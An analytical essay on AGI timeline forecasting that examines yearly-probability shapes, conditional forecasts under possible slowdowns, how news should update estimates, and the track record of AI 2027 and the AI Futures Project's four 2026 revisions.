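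80,000 Hours gives its fast scenario 40%, which works out to about a 15% chance of AGI each year if that scenario lasts until the end of 2029. The next 30% implies about 11% a year from 2030 through 2035, which puts the median in mid-2031. But the article says its percentages can easily move by 25 points depending on the day. Moving 25 points from the fast scenario to the slowest outcomes would put the median after 2035, while moving them the other way would put it around the end of 2028.

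A fall in the yearly probability of AGI from 15% to 11% requires a much smaller slowdown than a fall from 15% to 4%. If a forecaster thinks the effective compute needed for AGI is equally likely to lie in any of many orders of magnitude, each year's probability should be roughly proportional to the orders of magnitude by which effective compute grows that year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year now, and chip limits cut growth in physical compute to 1.5-fold while algorithms keep improving threefold, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold. That is 0.65 orders of magnitude, so the probability would fall to 65% of 15%, or about 10%. For the probability to fall to 4%, growth in effective compute would have to drop to about 1.8-fold a year, which would require algorithmic progress to slow sharply as well.

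In forecasts with this shape, the most likely year, the median and the mean are also far apart. With 15% a year followed by 4%, they are 2027, 2032 and late 2042. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, because it was their most likely year. They later added a note that their medians were somewhat later, so the title doesn't mean they thought AGI would probably exist by 2027.

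The AI Futures Project's forecasts for the Automated Coder in August have the same long tail, to different degrees:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts were about two years apart at the median but forty years apart at the 90% mark. Someone planning for the next three years might treat the two forecasts as much the same, but the difference matters to someone planning a pension.

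The shape also determines how far the median moves if AGI fails to arrive. If 2027 passes without it and the forecaster keeps the same yearly chances, the median moves from early 2032 to early 2036. Each further year without AGI adds another four years, so by the end of 2030 the median is nearly 2048. A critic might accuse the forecaster of constantly postponing the date, even though the yearly chances haven't changed.

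### What the possibility of a slowdown does to the date

A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown is useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down, because it describes what would happen without a slowdown. Someone who wants to know when AGI will arrive also has to account for the chance that companies or governments intervene.

Suppose the forecaster with the early 2032 median assigns a 30% chance to an intervention that rules out AGI in 2027 and 2028. If the intervention postpones everything that follows by two years, including the slowdown in computing growth, the overall median moves back ten months, to late 2032. If computing growth still slows after 2030, the intervention removes two of the four most promising years, and the overall median moves back almost three years, to autumn 2034.

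Sarma and colleagues recommend asking conditional questions for this reason. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular decision would change that chance. Forecasters could instead give one date for AGI if compute keeps growing, another if research compute is capped and a third if large training runs are paused. The differences between the dates would show how much the forecaster thinks each policy matters.

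Conditional forecasts are harder to score because their conditions may not be met. If governments stop large training runs in early 2027 and SAR doesn't arrive that year, the AI Futures Project's November forecast will be neither right nor wrong. Forecasters should say in advance how large a slowdown would void their forecast. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, which the group expects to set progress back by only a few days, is too small to do so.

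### How news should change a forecast

The same news should have different effects on people who expect different causes to matter. Consider two forecasters who both expect AGI in 2032 if existing methods are good enough and in 2044 if it needs a new idea. One stresses the past and is 90% confident that existing methods are enough. The other stresses the future and puts that chance at 10%. Their average dates are early 2033 and late 2042. Here is how four pieces of news might move them:

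| News | Forecaster who stresses the past | Forecaster who stresses the future |
|---|---|---|
| A new model does better than expected | 7 months earlier | 12 months earlier |
| A model misses a milestone despite getting the planned compute | 12 months later | 7 months later |
| Cancelled data centres delay training by a year | 11 months later | 1 month later |
| A new training method has a 20% chance of being the missing idea | 2 months earlier | 22 months earlier |

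These figures assume that the good result is twice as likely if existing methods are enough, and the miss twice as likely if they are not. They also assume that the data centres matter only if existing methods are enough, and that finding the missing idea would bring AGI forward from 2044 to 2034. Other assumptions would change the size of the revisions, but both forecasters should still revise their forecasts most when the news contradicts what they expected or concerns the cause they rely on.

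The reason for a missed milestone matters as much as the miss. If a company trains a model with all the compute it planned and the result is disappointing, existing methods may be weaker than people thought. If the model is late because a data centre had no power, the delay is evidence about power connections, not about the methods. Someone who treats both misses as signs that AI has "hit a wall" will lower their view of the methods too much in the second case.

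The trend in algorithmic efficiency already includes a steady supply of new training methods, so another new method should change the forecast date only if it gives a larger gain than usual or makes possible something that more compute could not.

Forecasters also have to apply the same standard to news in both directions. Tadepalli thinks people revised their forecasts too quickly after METR's assessment, and cites Google DeepMind's recovery as counterevidence. DeepMind caught up in late 2026 even though its internal models had seemed weaker than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Catching up should have been difficult if AI assistance now determined who makes progress. But DeepMind's internal models may have been better than outsiders thought, so its recovery justifies only a small revision.

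Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people should have moved their dates months before METR confirmed what the companies had been saying. He is right in principle. A forecaster who expects a coming report to bring their date forward by a year should bring it forward now, and leave for later only the changes that depend on the report being a surprise.

Writing down the important signs beforehand makes this easier. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect a long wait should reconsider if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. The second sign is useful even to someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea, because AI systems doing that research might help find it.

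### How recent forecasts have done

Most recent forecasts of AI capabilities were too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares results with predictions by experts, superforecasters and others. Some come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025:

| Question | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
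| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
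| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. When they predicted that something would happen within six months, it usually took six to eighteen.

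Todd explains several of his own misses. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a mistake about the future, since the faster trend continued. He had also misread existing data by treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, when at a steady exponential rate it takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%.

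These misses do not show that forecasts of AGI are too late by the same amount. Most of the questions concern mathematics, programming or revenue, and fast progress there may not carry over to other work. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. 80,000 Hours thinks the best argument against AGI by 2030 is that AI will stay poor at long, ill-defined work, and none of the questions in the table tests that directly.

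The misses are also correlated. If one cause affects several results, forecasters who misjudge it will be wrong about all of them. Equally correlated results provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent ones, where n is the number of results and ρ is the correlation between each pair. Five results with a correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. A long list of benchmark surprises may show little more than that reinforcement learning worked better than people expected.

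### The grades for *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions to compare its pace with that of real events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, a preliminary update had raised this to about 75%. The scenario was too fast, but Todd still counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

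The overall grade depends on how the predictions are grouped. Averaging by category in February gave 58% to 66%, while counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The grade for time horizons was either 66% or 104%, because the curve in the original chart did not match the model behind it.

The individual results are more useful because they show which causes the forecasters misjudged. OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but actual scores reached only 74.5%. Total compute grew roughly as predicted, but Lifland and Kokotajlo's best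 guess was that nobody had trained a model with much more compute than GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025.

Capabilities therefore kept improving quickly without one of the causes the scenario relied on. This is evidence that other methods made up much of the difference, but it does not show that large training runs no longer matter.

AI's contribution to research was also well behind the scenario, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. As a result, their estimate for the end of that year was close to the figure they had first given for its beginning. In the grades, this correction of a past misjudgment looks like slow progress.

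A forecaster can turn the grade into a date by assuming that the pace stays the same, but the date moves later if the causes of past progress are expected to slow. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly, and adjusting for this moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

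By November, AI's speedup of research seemed to be ahead of the scenario, though it had been one of the measures that lagged most. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right about Anthropic, the speedup is now at the level the scenario expected five months later.

### Four revisions in a year

The AI Futures Project's own forecasts changed four times between December 2025 and November 2026, for reasons that its updates describe in detail:

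| Date | Change | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model | AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) | Time horizons were growing faster; Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 (Kokotajlo) and January 2030 (Lifland) | New estimates from coding speed-ups and revenue |
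| November 2026 | SAR probably in 2027 (all authors) | AI seemed to be speeding up research much more than expected |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast date later, and the date moved earlier eleven months afterwards. The largest changes in both directions came from uncertainty about how much AI was helping researchers. The project knew far less about this than about computing power and time horizons, which it could measure reasonably well throughout.

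The April revision changed two estimates. Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened the doubling time for time horizons, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon the Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one. A simplified calculation shows how much each change might matter. Starting from three-hour tasks, with 2,000 working hours in a year, reaching three-year tasks takes 11 doublings, or 60 months at 5.5 months each. Reaching one-year tasks takes 9.4 doublings, or 37.5 months at four months each. By Shapley shares, about 15 of the 23 months saved come from faster progress and about 8 from the lower requirement. About a third of the change therefore came from Kokotajlo revising his opinion of a fixed quantity because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

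Adjusting for unknown problems has a mixed record too. The model behind *AI 2027* predicted superhuman coding in December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026, Lifland thought the later date looked more accurate and again added time for the same reason. Three months later, Lifland expected AI to be able to replace all of a company's human researchers during 2027. It was reasonable to be cautious both times, but an unknown mistake can make a model's date too late as well as too early.

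Three of the four revisions moved the date earlier, which is weak evidence of a consistent bias. If each revision were equally likely to move the date earlier or later, at least three of the four would move it in the same direction 62.5% of the time.

Forecasts of AGI itself will take even longer to check. The forecaster who gives AGI a 15% chance each year from 2027 through 2030 and the one who gives it 10% have medians more than five years apart. If we initially consider them equally likely to be right, and AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the probability that 15% was the better figure falls only from 50% to 44%. For now, we can learn more by checking their predictions about compute, research speed and difficult tasks, provided they wrote those predictions down.
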